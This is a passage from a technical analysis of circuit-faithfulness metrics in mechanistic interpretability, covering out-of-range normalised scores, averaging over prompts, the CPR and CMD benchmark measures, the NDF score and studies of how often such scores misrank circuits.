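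Hanna and Mueller think the Pythia circuit scored 3.48 because it lacks many important features that favour the garden-path reading. As they lowered the threshold and more features entered the circuit, the score slowly approached 1, though not steadily. It took many hundreds of features to get close to 1 in Pythia-70m and more than a thousand in Gemma-2-2b. These results support the view that the circuit is incomplete, but not necessarily their account of which features are missing.

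Their account also requires the full model to lean further from the garden path than the empty circuit does. If the missing features favour the garden path, the circuit must lean further from it than the full model, and it can then score above 1 only if the empty circuit lies on the other side of the full model. That is possible even though Pythia-70m prefers the garden-path reading of these sentences, because a model with all its features set to zero might prefer a comma even more strongly. If the empty circuit instead leans further from the garden path than the full model, the same score of 3.48 would mean that the circuit favours the garden path more than the full model does, and that the missing features oppose it. Only the two baseline values, for the full model and the empty circuit, can show which case applies.

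The choice of metric may also have contributed. Hanna and Mueller selected features by their effect on a difference in probabilities but scored the circuits on a difference in logits. When both continuations are improbable, a feature that matters to the logit difference may barely change the probability difference. The search could then drop that feature, and its absence would affect the score.

It is harder to say how much of the 3.48 reflects the size of the overshoot. The score averages ratios over a small set of sentences, and the dataset has only 24 of each type. If 23 of them scored exactly 1, one sentence with a small gap and a score of 60.5 would raise the average to 3.48. The gradual approach to 1 makes this extreme case unlikely, but small gaps may still have inflated the average.

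The features in a circuit can still matter when its score is out of range. Hanna and Mueller switched groups of interpretable features on or off to push Pythia-70m towards the reading it normally disfavours. This reversed the model's preference for both types of sentence, while changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The result held on a larger set of almost 16,000 sentences. However, the features in these circuits don't combine to reproduce the model's output.

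### Three multiple-choice questions

*Query Circuits* provides the best worked cases, listing the raw outputs behind three out-of-range scores. The researchers chose three marketing questions at random from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. To corrupt a question, they replaced its text with "Which is the most possible answer?" and left the four options unchanged. The metric is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three incorrect ones. It ranges from −0.33 to 1, and is 0 when the correct option is as probable as the average incorrect one.

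| Query | Edges in circuit | Full model | Corrupted run | Circuit | Gap | Published f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.22 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.43 | −1.57 |

Scores calculated from the rounded outputs in the table are 2.17, 1.36 and −1.53, which only approximately match the reported scores. Rounding to two decimal places is enough to explain the differences. The unrounded outputs could give a first score from 2.00 to 2.36, a second from 1.30 to 1.43 and a third from −1.60 to −1.48. The first range is the widest because query 1 has the smallest gap and the highest score.

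Query 1's score of 2.17 reflects a real overshoot, magnified by the small gap between the full model and the corrupted run. The full model slightly disfavours the correct option, while the circuit slightly favours it. If the four options share all the probability, the correct one gets about 22% from the full model, 13% in the corrupted run and 33% from the circuit. The circuit exceeds the full model by 0.14 on the metric, which would have given a score of 1.33 with the gap of query 3.

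The scale stretches more on some queries than on others, as the metric's limits show. Possible scores run from −2.0 to 1.1 on query 3 and from −1.4 to 9.7 on query 1, so a score of 2.15 is impossible on query 3 but well within the range on query 1.

In query 2 the gap is negative, because the model favours the correct option more strongly without the question than with it. The circuit's metric is 0.09, below the full model's 0.17, even though the circuit contains about 65% of the model's edges. Because the gap is negative, this shortfall produces a score above one, 1.32.

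A reversed gap can also produce a score between 0 and 1. On query 2, a circuit with a metric of 0.30 would favour the correct option much more strongly than the full model does, but it would score 0.41, which a reader would take for a partial recovery of the model's performance. Checking only the scores outside the range from 0 to 1 would miss this case.

Query 3's gap is positive and the largest of the three, so its negative score reflects a real failure. The full model strongly favours the correct option, but the circuit gives it less probability than the average wrong option. The score of −1.57 still needs careful interpretation, because the corrupted run, which sets the zero point, has an unusually high metric of 0.53 even without the question. The researchers attribute this to position bias, a tendency to prefer an option because of its place in the list. A circuit that gave all four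 options the same probability would have a metric of 0 and score −1.23. Most of the distance below zero therefore comes from losing the corrupted run's preference for the correct option, and the rest from favouring the wrong options.

If the test ablates edges with corrupted activations, as the search does, the empty circuit has the corrupted run's metric of 0.53. In that case, keeping 5,000 edges clean gave a worse result than keeping none, perhaps because later components received a mixture of clean and corrupted signals that neither prompt would produce.

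Most circuit scores on the full IOI dataset stayed between 0 and 1. The difference from MMLU makes sense given how the two tasks corrupt a prompt. In IOI, the corrupted run has almost no preference, so the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is large. The corrupted MMLU prompt still contains the answer options, and the model can favour the correct one through bias or by guessing from the options alone, which narrows the gap.

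### Circuits tested on another task

Negative scores also occur when researchers test a circuit on a task it was not built for. Rai and colleagues searched for separate circuits for several tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 5% of the model's edges. Their addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, a task in which two objects are in lettered boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

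The sign of −0.17 is probably reliable. The model answers 96.2% of these two-item prompts correctly, and the corrupted prompt asks about a box that is not in the list, so neither item is correct. The average gap should therefore be positive and fairly large. The addition circuit did slightly worse than the corrupted baseline. Rai and colleagues take the low scores in both directions as evidence that the two tasks use different mechanisms. This argument depends on how far −0.17 is from 0.60, and the negative sign adds little to it, since a score of 0 would have supported the same conclusion.

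They use a similar comparison to test whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another version. They count the transfer as a failure only if the circuit scores lower than the second version's own circuit by more than a margin for noise. This criterion is one-sided, so a circuit that scored 2 would count as a successful transfer even if it behaved very differently from the model.

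Rai and colleagues also restrict each model to tasks that it performs with reasonable accuracy. This makes small gaps less likely, because corrupting the prompt may barely reduce the performance of a model that cannot do the task. However, some versions of a task can still be much harder than others. GPT-2 small answers about 99% of standard IOI prompts correctly, but only 68.4% when an extra sentence separates the two clauses and 60.8% when there are three people. Small or negative gaps are likely to be more common on these harder versions.

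High accuracy does not guarantee a usable gap between the full model and the corrupted run, however. *Query Circuits* drew its MMLU categories from those in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the one under study, had scored at least 95%, and did not select questions by the studied model's own accuracy. Even a filter on that model's answers could have kept query 2, where the full model favours the correct option over the average wrong one. The corrupted run favours the correct option more, which only a check of the gap itself would reveal.

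### Clipping, absolute values and exclusion

The table applies four possible rules for handling out-of-range scores to the three MMLU queries. The cut-off of 0.2 in the last row is only an example.

| Rule | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the score as calculated | 2.15 | 1.32 | −1.57 |
| Clip to the range from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Divide by the absolute value of the gap | 2.15 | −1.32 | −1.57 |
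| Exclude gaps below 0.2 | excluded | excluded | −1.57 |

Reporting the score as calculated keeps the most information. Because Hanna and Mueller did not cap their score of 3.48 at 1, they could infer that their circuit lacked important features. But readers still need the raw outputs to tell the real overshoot in query 1 from the shortfall in query 2.

Clipping replaces every score above 1 with 1 and every negative score with 0. It limits the influence of extreme prompts, so a score of 20,000% can no longer dominate an average, but it also turns an overshoot into a perfect score. Queries 1 and 2 would both count as perfect matches, although in query 1 the circuit and the model favour opposite answers. Clipping at 0 distorts the results less, because a bad score becomes only slightly less bad, but it would still erase the difference between a circuit that does nothing and one that makes the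 output worse. NDF avoids these false perfect scores and gives the three circuits 0.00, 0.68 and 0.00.

Dividing by the absolute value of the gap ensures that a higher score always means a higher metric, which corrects the direction of query 2. However, when the gap is negative, the full model scores −1 instead of 1, and so does a circuit that matches it perfectly. If two out of ten prompts had negative gaps, a circuit identical to the full model would average 0.6. The rule also doesn't fix the problem of small gaps.

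Excluding prompts with small gaps removes the scores that the denominator inflates most. Researchers can choose the cut-off from the uncertainty in the outputs and the accuracy they need. For example, if each output is uncertain by 0.05 logits and an in-range score must be accurate to within 0.1, the formula for the error gives a minimum gap of 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1 logit. However, the excluded prompts are those on which the corruption makes little difference to the model, so the average then describes only prompts on which it makes a large difference. Researchers who use this rule should report how many prompts they excluded.

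Excluding prompts with negative gaps is harder to justify when the gaps are large. In query 2, reading the question lowers the model's preference for the correct option from 0.39 to 0.17. This drop is part of the model's behaviour, so a circuit that reproduced it would be faithful and would still score exactly 1. However, a higher score on this prompt means a lower metric, so "recovering performance" no longer describes what the circuit does. Reporting these prompts separately would preserve the finding without mixing them with prompts where a higher score means a higher metric.

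The choice of rule matters less when a paper publishes the outputs of the full model, the baseline and the circuit next to each score, as the table in *Query Circuits* does. Readers can calculate any of these scores from the three outputs, but they cannot recover the outputs from a score.

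## Averaging over prompts and integrating over circuit sizes

A published score usually combines results from many prompts, and a benchmark result may also combine ten circuit sizes. The averaging formula determines how much weight a unit of the score on one prompt, or at one size, gets relative to a unit on another. Papers often don't discuss this weighting.

### Dividing before or after averaging

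Suppose researchers test a circuit on two prompts. On the first, the endpoint gap is 4 logits and the circuit recovers 3 of them. On the second, the gap is 0.1 and the circuit recovers 0.5. If they average the outputs and then divide, the score is (3 + 0.5) / (4 + 0.1) = 0.85. If they divide on each prompt and then average, the scores are 0.75 and 5.00, and their mean is 2.88.

Write Gᵢ for the gap on prompt i and fᵢ for the circuit's score there. The circuit recovers Gᵢfᵢ, so the ratio of means is

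Σ Gᵢ fᵢ / Σ Gᵢ

The ratio of means is an average of the per-prompt scores, weighted by each prompt's gap. The first prompt in the example gets 98% of the weight, compared with half in the mean of ratios. A one-logit change affects the ratio of means equally on every prompt, whereas its effect on the mean of ratios is 40 times larger on a prompt with a gap of 0.1 logits than on one with a gap of 4.

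The difference between the two has a simple form:

mean of ratios − ratio of means = −Cov(G, f) / (mean of G)

The two are equal if the scores are uncorrelated with the gaps. The mean of ratios is higher if the circuit tends to score higher on prompts with small gaps, as in the example.

Miller and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's score both ways, using the plain ratio and ablating whole heads. The 87% reported in 2022 comes from averaging the logit differences before taking the ratio. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores. For the two averages to differ in this direction, the circuit must have scored higher on prompts where the full model's logit difference was small. A few prompts could be enough to cause this, since some scored tens of thousands of percent. In an average over 1,000 prompts, a single score of 20,000% adds 20 percentage points.

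Either kind of average also depends on the mix of prompts in the dataset. Miller and colleagues found consistently higher scores when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than when it came second.

A negative gap reverses the direction of a single prompt's score. In the ratio of means, it also gives that prompt a negative weight, so the result can lie outside the range of the individual scores. If the gaps are 4 and −1 and the circuit's scores are 0.5 and 1, the ratio of means is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33. Improving the circuit's match on the second prompt could lower this ratio.

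Recent papers use both versions. *The Validation Gap* and Hanna and Mueller's study of garden-path sentences average per-prompt ratios. *Query Circuits* uses a dataset-level ratio for circuits that explain a whole task, but averages per-prompt scores for circuits that explain a single prompt. It compares the two kinds on IOI, each with 1,000 edges. The single-prompt circuits recovered less than 50% of GPT-2 small's performance on average, while the whole-task circuit recovered roughly 65% of the model's overall performance on the dataset. If these figures follow the two definitions, some of the difference could come from the averaging rather than the circuits.

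The ratio of means is safer for describing the whole dataset, because no single small gap can dominate it. But like the mean of ratios, it can hide large errors on individual prompts. A circuit that scores 0 on one prompt and 2 on another with the same gap gets a perfect 1 under either method. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that a good circuit should also have low variance across prompts, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case along with the average.

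### The weight of each circuit size

Most search methods produce a ranking of edges, which gives a different circuit at every size. Mueller and colleagues did not want the choice of size to decide which method looks best, so their benchmark combines the scores from many sizes. Write f(k) for the score of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

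CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. The benchmark estimates both areas from ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Each size therefore gets a weight of half the distance between the sizes on either side of it. For instance, the 50% circuit gets a weight of (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4.

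The sizes are spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the integral runs over k itself. To show how much this matters, the table's last column gives the weights the same sizes would have on a logarithmic axis.

| Circuit size | Share of weight in CPR and CMD | Share on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes) | 3.4% | 50% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 12% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
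| 50% | 40% | 12% |
| 100% | 25% | 5% |

The four largest sizes account for about 93% of the weight. The published results for random circuits confirm that the size axis is linear. On a linear axis, a circuit that scores 0 at every size up to 50%, and 1 only when it includes the whole model, would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. On a logarithmic axis of length 1, it would get 0.05 and 0.95. Mueller and colleagues report CPRs of 0.25 to 0.32 and CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits.

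These weights do little to reward finding small circuits. The range of 1–2% of the edges, which Hanna and colleagues aimed for, contributes less than 3% of either area. Suppose one method finds perfect circuits at every size from 1% upwards, another does so only from 10% upwards, and each scores 0 at smaller sizes. Their CPRs are 0.99 and 0.93. The second method needs ten times as many edges but loses only 0.07, and it could make up the difference by scoring 1.17 instead of 1 at the 50% size. On a logarithmic axis it would lose 0.33.

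The full model scores 1 by definition and gets a quarter of the weight, so it adds 0.25 to every method's CPR and nothing to its CMD. Half of the axis lies between the last two sizes, where the trapezoidal rule treats f as a straight line from its value at 50% to 1. The rule can also give an inaccurate CMD when the curve crosses 1. If f is 0.5 at one size and 1.5 at the next, the distance from 1 is 0.5 at both, so the estimated average distance is 0.5. But a straight line between the two scores passes through 1, and its average distance from 1 is 0.25.

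The size axis also relies on a linear assumption. To compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only one of the d numbers in a node's output, that number counts as 1/d of those edges. This makes sizes comparable, but a number that carries most of the node's information adds as much to the circuit's size as one that carries none.

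The area under a faithfulness curve also doesn't show the circuit size at which one method overtakes another. *Query Circuits* reports that, on astronomy questions from MMLU, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the model, to do better than random edges. Someone who wants a circuit that is 1% of the model needs to know this, even if the overall area is good.

### Overshoot and shortfall

Suppose a method's circuits score 1.5 at the 10%, 20% and 50% sizes and 1 everywhere else. Those three sizes have a total weight of 0.675, so the overshoot of 0.5 adds 0.34 to the area. The CPR is 1.34 and the CMD is 0.34. If the circuits score 0.5 at the same sizes instead, the CPR is 0.66 and the CMD is again 0.34. The overshoot therefore counts as an improvement under CPR, while under CMD it counts the same as the shortfall.

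Together, however, the two measures can separate them. Let O be the total weighted overshoot and U the total weighted shortfall. The weights add up to 0.999, because the smallest size is 0.1%, so

CPR = 0.999 + O − U and CMD = O + U

Solving for O gives (CPR + CMD − 0.999) / 2, and U is CMD − O. This works only if both measures are computed on the same circuits, which they usually are not. Mueller and colleagues pick the edges with the highest scores when computing CPR, which favours edges that help the task, but they rank edges by absolute score when computing CMD, which also brings in edges that strongly hurt it.

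Two of their methods, uniform gradient sampling (UGS) and information flow routes (IFR), never give an edge a negative score, so the two rules should select the same circuits for each method. UGS learns a probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. IFR scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, without intervening on the model. The last two columns of the table follow from the published CPR and CMD.

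| Circuits | CPR | CMD | Overshoot | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 1.5 at three sizes | 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Invented, 0.5 at three sizes | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| UGS, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| IFR, Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The two real methods, UGS and IFR, have nearly the same CMD. UGS's distance comes almost entirely from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, whereas IFR's comes mostly from circuits that favour it less strongly.

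A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would get a CPR of about 1, so a higher value requires overshoot. EAP-IG, for example, has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. Subtracting the full model's fixed contribution of 0.25 and dividing by the remaining weight gives an average score of 3.9 for the smaller circuits. On average, these circuits move the logit difference almost four times as far from the lower baseline as the full model does.

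### The dispute over CMD

Mueller and colleagues keep both measures because researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help a model perform a task, and the other is to find every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. Many papers mix the two, for instance by searching for all influential components and then rewarding high performance. CPR suits the first goal and CMD the second. The second goal matters most when researchers want to explain the whole algorithm or a behaviour they consider undesirable.

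Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed. If a method correctly finds a component that strongly hurts task performance, the absolute-value rule adds it to the circuit early. The circuit's score then falls and its CMD rises, so CMD penalises the method for a correct finding. The rule also discards the sign, so CMD doesn't measure whether the method got it right.

A small example supports part of this objection. Suppose five components that do not interact add 4, −3, 1, 1 and 1 to a logit difference that starts at 0, so the full model's logit difference is 4. The table shows equally weighted averages over the five circuit sizes for three different orders of adding the components.

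| Position of the −3 component | f after each addition | Mean f | Mean distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (correct order by absolute size) | 1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 1, 1.25, 1.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Last | 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 1 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

A method that estimates every component correctly has a mean distance of 0.30, while one that underestimates the negative component and adds it fourth has a mean distance of 0.20. An accurate method can therefore get a worse CMD than an inaccurate one, as Edin and colleagues warn. But adding the negative component last is no better than adding it second, because the circuits without it overshoot. CMD penalises a circuit both for lacking a negative component and for including one before the positive components that balance it.

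The mean of f, which corresponds to CPR, is highest when the negative component comes last. That order uses the signs well, but its four-component circuit scores 1.75. The example also suggests that the rule for choosing edges is part of the problem. A researcher who knows all five values could choose an order that keeps the output close to 4, and that order would score well on CMD.

The dispute matters for judging Edin and colleagues' method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), which changes how gradients flow backwards through the model to account for components that interact. On CPR, GIM beats EAP-IG in all 11 combinations of model and task, averaging 2.13 against 1.56. On CMD, both average 0.07, and GIM is better in three combinations, worse in four and level in four. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM could lead on CPR because it more reliably tells helpful edges from harmful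 ones, a distinction that CMD's selection rule ignores. They put the CMD results in an appendix, for transparency.

### When the two measures rank methods differently

The original benchmark results contain sharper disagreements. In this table, exact patching measures the effect of corrupting each edge separately. NAP-IG is a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients and scores parts of nodes instead of edges.

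| Model and task | Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | NAP-IG | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Exact patching | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | EAP | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 |

On the multiple-choice task in Llama, NAP-IG, a node-level method, has the highest CPR of any method tested, but its CMD is almost four times that of EAP. A node-level method also has the highest CPR on this task in Gemma. These CPRs are exceptions to Mueller and colleagues' claim that node-level circuits do poorly on both measures, though the claim fits many of their results.

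EAP's CPR and CMD scores on IOI in Qwen must come from different circuits. The two measures add up to at least 0.999 for any one set of circuits, but EAP's CPR of 0.26 and CMD of 0.15 add up to only 0.41. Its CPR is no better than the 0.28 of random circuits, but its CMD is far better than their 0.72. Choosing edges by absolute score clearly gave much more faithful circuits here than choosing them by signed score. Rankings may therefore differ between the two measures as much because the circuits differ as because the goals do. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to calculate both measures for each set of circuits.

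A milder version of the same disagreement appeared in a community competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit-search methods from three teams, scored on a private test set. The strongest entry on CPR, from Mondorf's team, averages the edge scores of three gradient-based methods and a learned edge mask. An entry from Nikankin's team did especially well on CMD. It discards edges whose estimated scores change sign when the training examples are resampled, reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful edges, and fills the rest with the edges that have the largest absolute scores.

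| Model and task | CPR, Mondorf | CPR, Nikankin | CMD, Mondorf | CMD, Nikankin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the measure. The three cases that both teams entered give limited support for this. Mondorf's entry has the higher CPR in all three, while Nikankin's has the lower CMD in two, each time by 0.01. The results are given to two decimal places without error bars, so a difference this small may mean little. Nikankin's entry does show that a method can use the signs of its estimates and still get a very low CMD, which is relevant to the dispute over CMD.

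The public leaderboard adds one more nonlinear step. Besides a plain average over tasks and models, it shows an average of each result after a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Mueller and colleagues use the sigmoid to keep any one column from dominating, because the possible range of CPR and CMD differs between tasks. The two averages can rank methods differently. A method with CPRs of 1.0 and 3.2 on two tasks has a higher plain average than a method with 2.0 on both (2.10 against 2.00), but a lower average after the sigmoid (0.85 against 0.88). CMD is never negative, so its transformed values fall only in the upper half of the range from 0 to 1.

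### A bounded score for single prompts

The distance from 1 can also score one circuit on one prompt. *Query Circuits* does this with Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), which it derives from CMD. NDF divides the circuit's distance from the full model by the endpoint gap and subtracts the result from 1, with a floor of 0.

NDF mainly makes averages more stable. It stays between 0 and 1, so no single prompt can dominate an average, as the MMLU questions with scores of 2.15 and −1.57 could. The sign of the gap no longer matters, because the formula uses only its size. Errors in opposite directions also no longer cancel. Two prompts with f of 0.5 and 1.5 have a mean f of 1 but a mean NDF of 0.5. This last benefit depends on calculating NDF for each prompt separately. If researchers averaged the outputs first and the gaps were equal, these errors would cancel and NDF would be 1.

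NDF discards the direction of a circuit's error, which researchers need if they want to know whether the circuit is missing helpful or harmful components. It also doesn't distinguish a distance of one gap from a distance of a hundred.

Small gaps are still a problem, but they now lower the average instead of inflating it. On the two prompts with gaps of 4 and 0.1, the circuit's NDF is 0.75 and 0, with a mean of 0.38, compared with the earlier summaries of 0.85 and 2.88 for the same outputs. The second prompt gets the lower score even though the circuit's output is only 0.4 logits away from the full model's, compared with 1 logit on the first. When corruption barely changes the model's output, a circuit can closely match the full model and still score 0.

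An average NDF also needs careful wording. *Query Circuits* reports that circuits with 1.3% of the edges recover, on average, about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question. Under NDF, this means that the distance from the full model, capped at one gap, averages about 40% of the gap. Every circuit might fall short by 40%, every circuit might overshoot by 40%, or 60% of the circuits might match the model exactly while the others miss by at least a full gap. "Recovering 60%" describes only the first case.

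### Closeness depends on the output scale

Changing from logits to probabilities can reverse how two circuits rank by NDF, as it did for those with logit differences of 2 and 8. The circuit at 8 was already at the floor of 0 in logits, where NDF is capped, but the reversal also happens when both circuits score well above that floor.

Suppose again that there are only two possible answers. The lower baseline is 0, the full model's logit difference is 4, and two circuits have logit differences of 2.5 and 6.

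| Circuit's logit difference | Probability difference | Distance in logits | Distance in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.848 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Both distances are in units of the endpoint gap. The circuit at 2.5 is closer to the model than the circuit at 6 in logits (NDF of 0.62 against 0.50), but the circuit at 6 is closer in probabilities (0.97 against 0.88).

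Because the full model's probability difference is 0.964, an overshoot can produce a distance of at most 0.037. A circuit with a logit difference below about 3.3 therefore ranks behind every circuit that overshoots, even one with a logit difference of 40. NDF's formula treats overshoots and shortfalls equally, but on this scale only a shortfall can produce a large distance.

The choice matters in practice because *Query Circuits* uses probabilities for its MMLU questions, while Mueller and colleagues use logit differences for CMD. Moving CMD to probabilities would make overshooting circuits look better wherever the full model is confident. Changing the scale can also affect CPR comparisons when one method is ahead at some circuit sizes and behind at others, because the scale affects how much each lead counts, as it did for circuits A and B across two prompts.

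## Tests of whether the score prefers the better circuit

Rescaling outputs can, in theory, reverse a ranking of circuits. To test whether faithfulness scores rank real circuits wrongly, researchers need a separate measure of which circuit is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses such a measure to compare many pairs of circuits. The circuits in each pair are the same size, because a larger circuit would usually preserve more of the model's behaviour.

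### Edited circuits and discovered circuits

The study covers 14 tasks. Four have published circuits in pretrained models: IOI, greater-than and acronym completion in GPT-2 small, and a docstring task in which a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The other ten come from InterpBench, whose models have known circuits.

The researchers made alternatives to a known circuit by replacing some of its components with the same number from outside it. They replaced as few as one component and as many as 75% of them. Most tasks had 180 edited circuits, which form 16,110 pairs.

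The researchers then measured each circuit in two ways. Its faithfulness score is the negative KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's, averaged over 100 validation prompts. Its held-out agreement is the percentage of its answers on 100 other prompts that match the model's, including the model's mistakes. For the greater-than task, the researchers instead counted how often the predicted year was later than the starting year. The score misranks two circuits when it ranks the one with the lower held-out result above the other.

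The researchers always measured held-out results under resample ablation, with replacement activations from three different prompts for each test prompt, but computed the faithfulness score under resample, mean and zero ablation. They also compared circuits found by four search methods, each run 30 times per task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which removes edges as long as the output distribution barely changes) and Edge-SP (which learns which edges to keep). The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs, and the rows for search methods pool the four tasks with pretrained models.

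| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited, greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited, docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Edited, acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Found by EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

On the greater-than task under zero ablation, the score ranked the better circuit first in fewer than half of the pairs. In the misranked pairs, the circuit ranked first was right 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other. No search method produced these edited circuits, so a poor search cannot explain the result.

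Under resampling, the discovered circuits have higher misranking rates than the edited ones, partly because they differ less in agreement. Edited IOI circuits range from an average agreement of 99% after one swap to 48% after the largest edits, and even a crude score can separate those. On greater-than, the circuits from EAP-IG and Edge-SP have average agreements between 99.7% and 99.8%, so they are much harder to rank. A misranking rate therefore depends on how much the candidate circuits differ as well as on the score.

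### The cost of a wrong choice

Many of the misrankings under resampling involve circuits with nearly equal held-out results. Among the 959 misranked pairs of discovered circuits in pretrained models, the median difference was 0.67 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, since each of the 100 test prompts is run three times. If two equally good circuits differed on only two answers, the same circuit would do better on both half the time by chance. The difference was at least five points in only 36 of the misranked pairs, less than 1% of all pairs compared.

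Choosing at random would misrank about 42% of the pairs of discovered circuits in pretrained models, since about 15% had tied held-out results and could not count as misranked. The KL score misranked 18% under resampling, much better than chance, but 41% under zero ablation, hardly better than chance. Differences of at least five points were also more common under zero ablation, where they occurred in 506 of 2,192 misrankings.

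### Results for logit and probability differences

These rates are for KL divergence, so they do not apply directly to normalised faithfulness, f. However, the researchers also calculated logit differences and probability differences from the same runs, and the percentages of misranked pairs were similar for all three scores.

| Score | Edited circuits, all tasks, resample | Discovered circuits, pretrained models, resample | Discovered circuits, pretrained models, zero |
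|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.7 | 18.0 | 41.2 |
| Logit difference | 6.1 | 16.4 | 38.2 |
| Probability difference | 5.2 | 17.6 | 39.9 |

The logit-difference results carry over to f if both circuits in a pair have the same lower baseline, the average endpoint gap is positive, and researchers average the outputs before dividing. Normalisation then preserves the order of the two circuits, so f misranks the same pairs as the logit difference. The results do not carry over to averages of per-prompt ratios or to scores such as NDF that reward closeness to 1.

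On IOI under zero ablation, the logit difference ranked the worse edited circuit above the better one in 79% of pairs, and f would do the same under these conditions. KL divergence did so in 19.5% of pairs on the same runs. The gap may arise because the logit difference keeps rising when a circuit overshoots the model, whereas any departure from the model's distribution raises KL divergence. The published rates do not show whether the higher-ranked circuits did overshoot.

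Scores with similar misranking rates can still misrank different pairs. Across the three ablations, either the logit difference or the probability difference, but not both, ranked the worse circuit higher in about a quarter of the pairs of discovered circuits in pretrained models. Switching scores therefore changed many rankings without making them more reliable overall.

On some tasks the probability difference misranked far more pairs than the logit difference. For edited docstring circuits under resampling, the rates were 53% and 6%. But the two scores differ in more than the shape of the output scale. When there are several wrong answers, the logit difference averages their logits, so an implausible answer counts as much as a plausible one. The probability difference adds up their probabilities, and it also falls when probability moves to words outside the set of candidate answers. IOI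 is a simpler comparison because it has only two candidate names. There the probability difference misranked 9.8% of pairs and the logit difference 2.9%, but the combined probability of the two names can still affect the rate for the probability difference.

### How much the ablated context explains

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes misranking to "context distortion", meaning that two circuits can react differently when ablation changes their inputs. On this account, the interaction between a circuit and its complement affects how circuits rank.

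To test the explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search experiment. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in their held-out results, and KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher on both the validation and the held-out prompts. The researchers kept both circuits fixed but restored some of the excluded connections to their activations in the intact model on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of connections, grouped by the component that receives them.

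In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made KL divergence rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically one group with 17 connections. This is good evidence that a ranking can depend on a few signals from outside the circuits.

Reversing the ranking by restoring signals is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original mistake. The researchers did not run matched random controls, and with 50 attempts per pair, a ranking could reverse by chance. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one would succeed in 92% of pairs. Checking the same selection on held-out prompts guards against results that depend on particular prompts, but does not correct for the number of attempts. Running the search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoration reverses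 any ranking. The researchers acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute itself.

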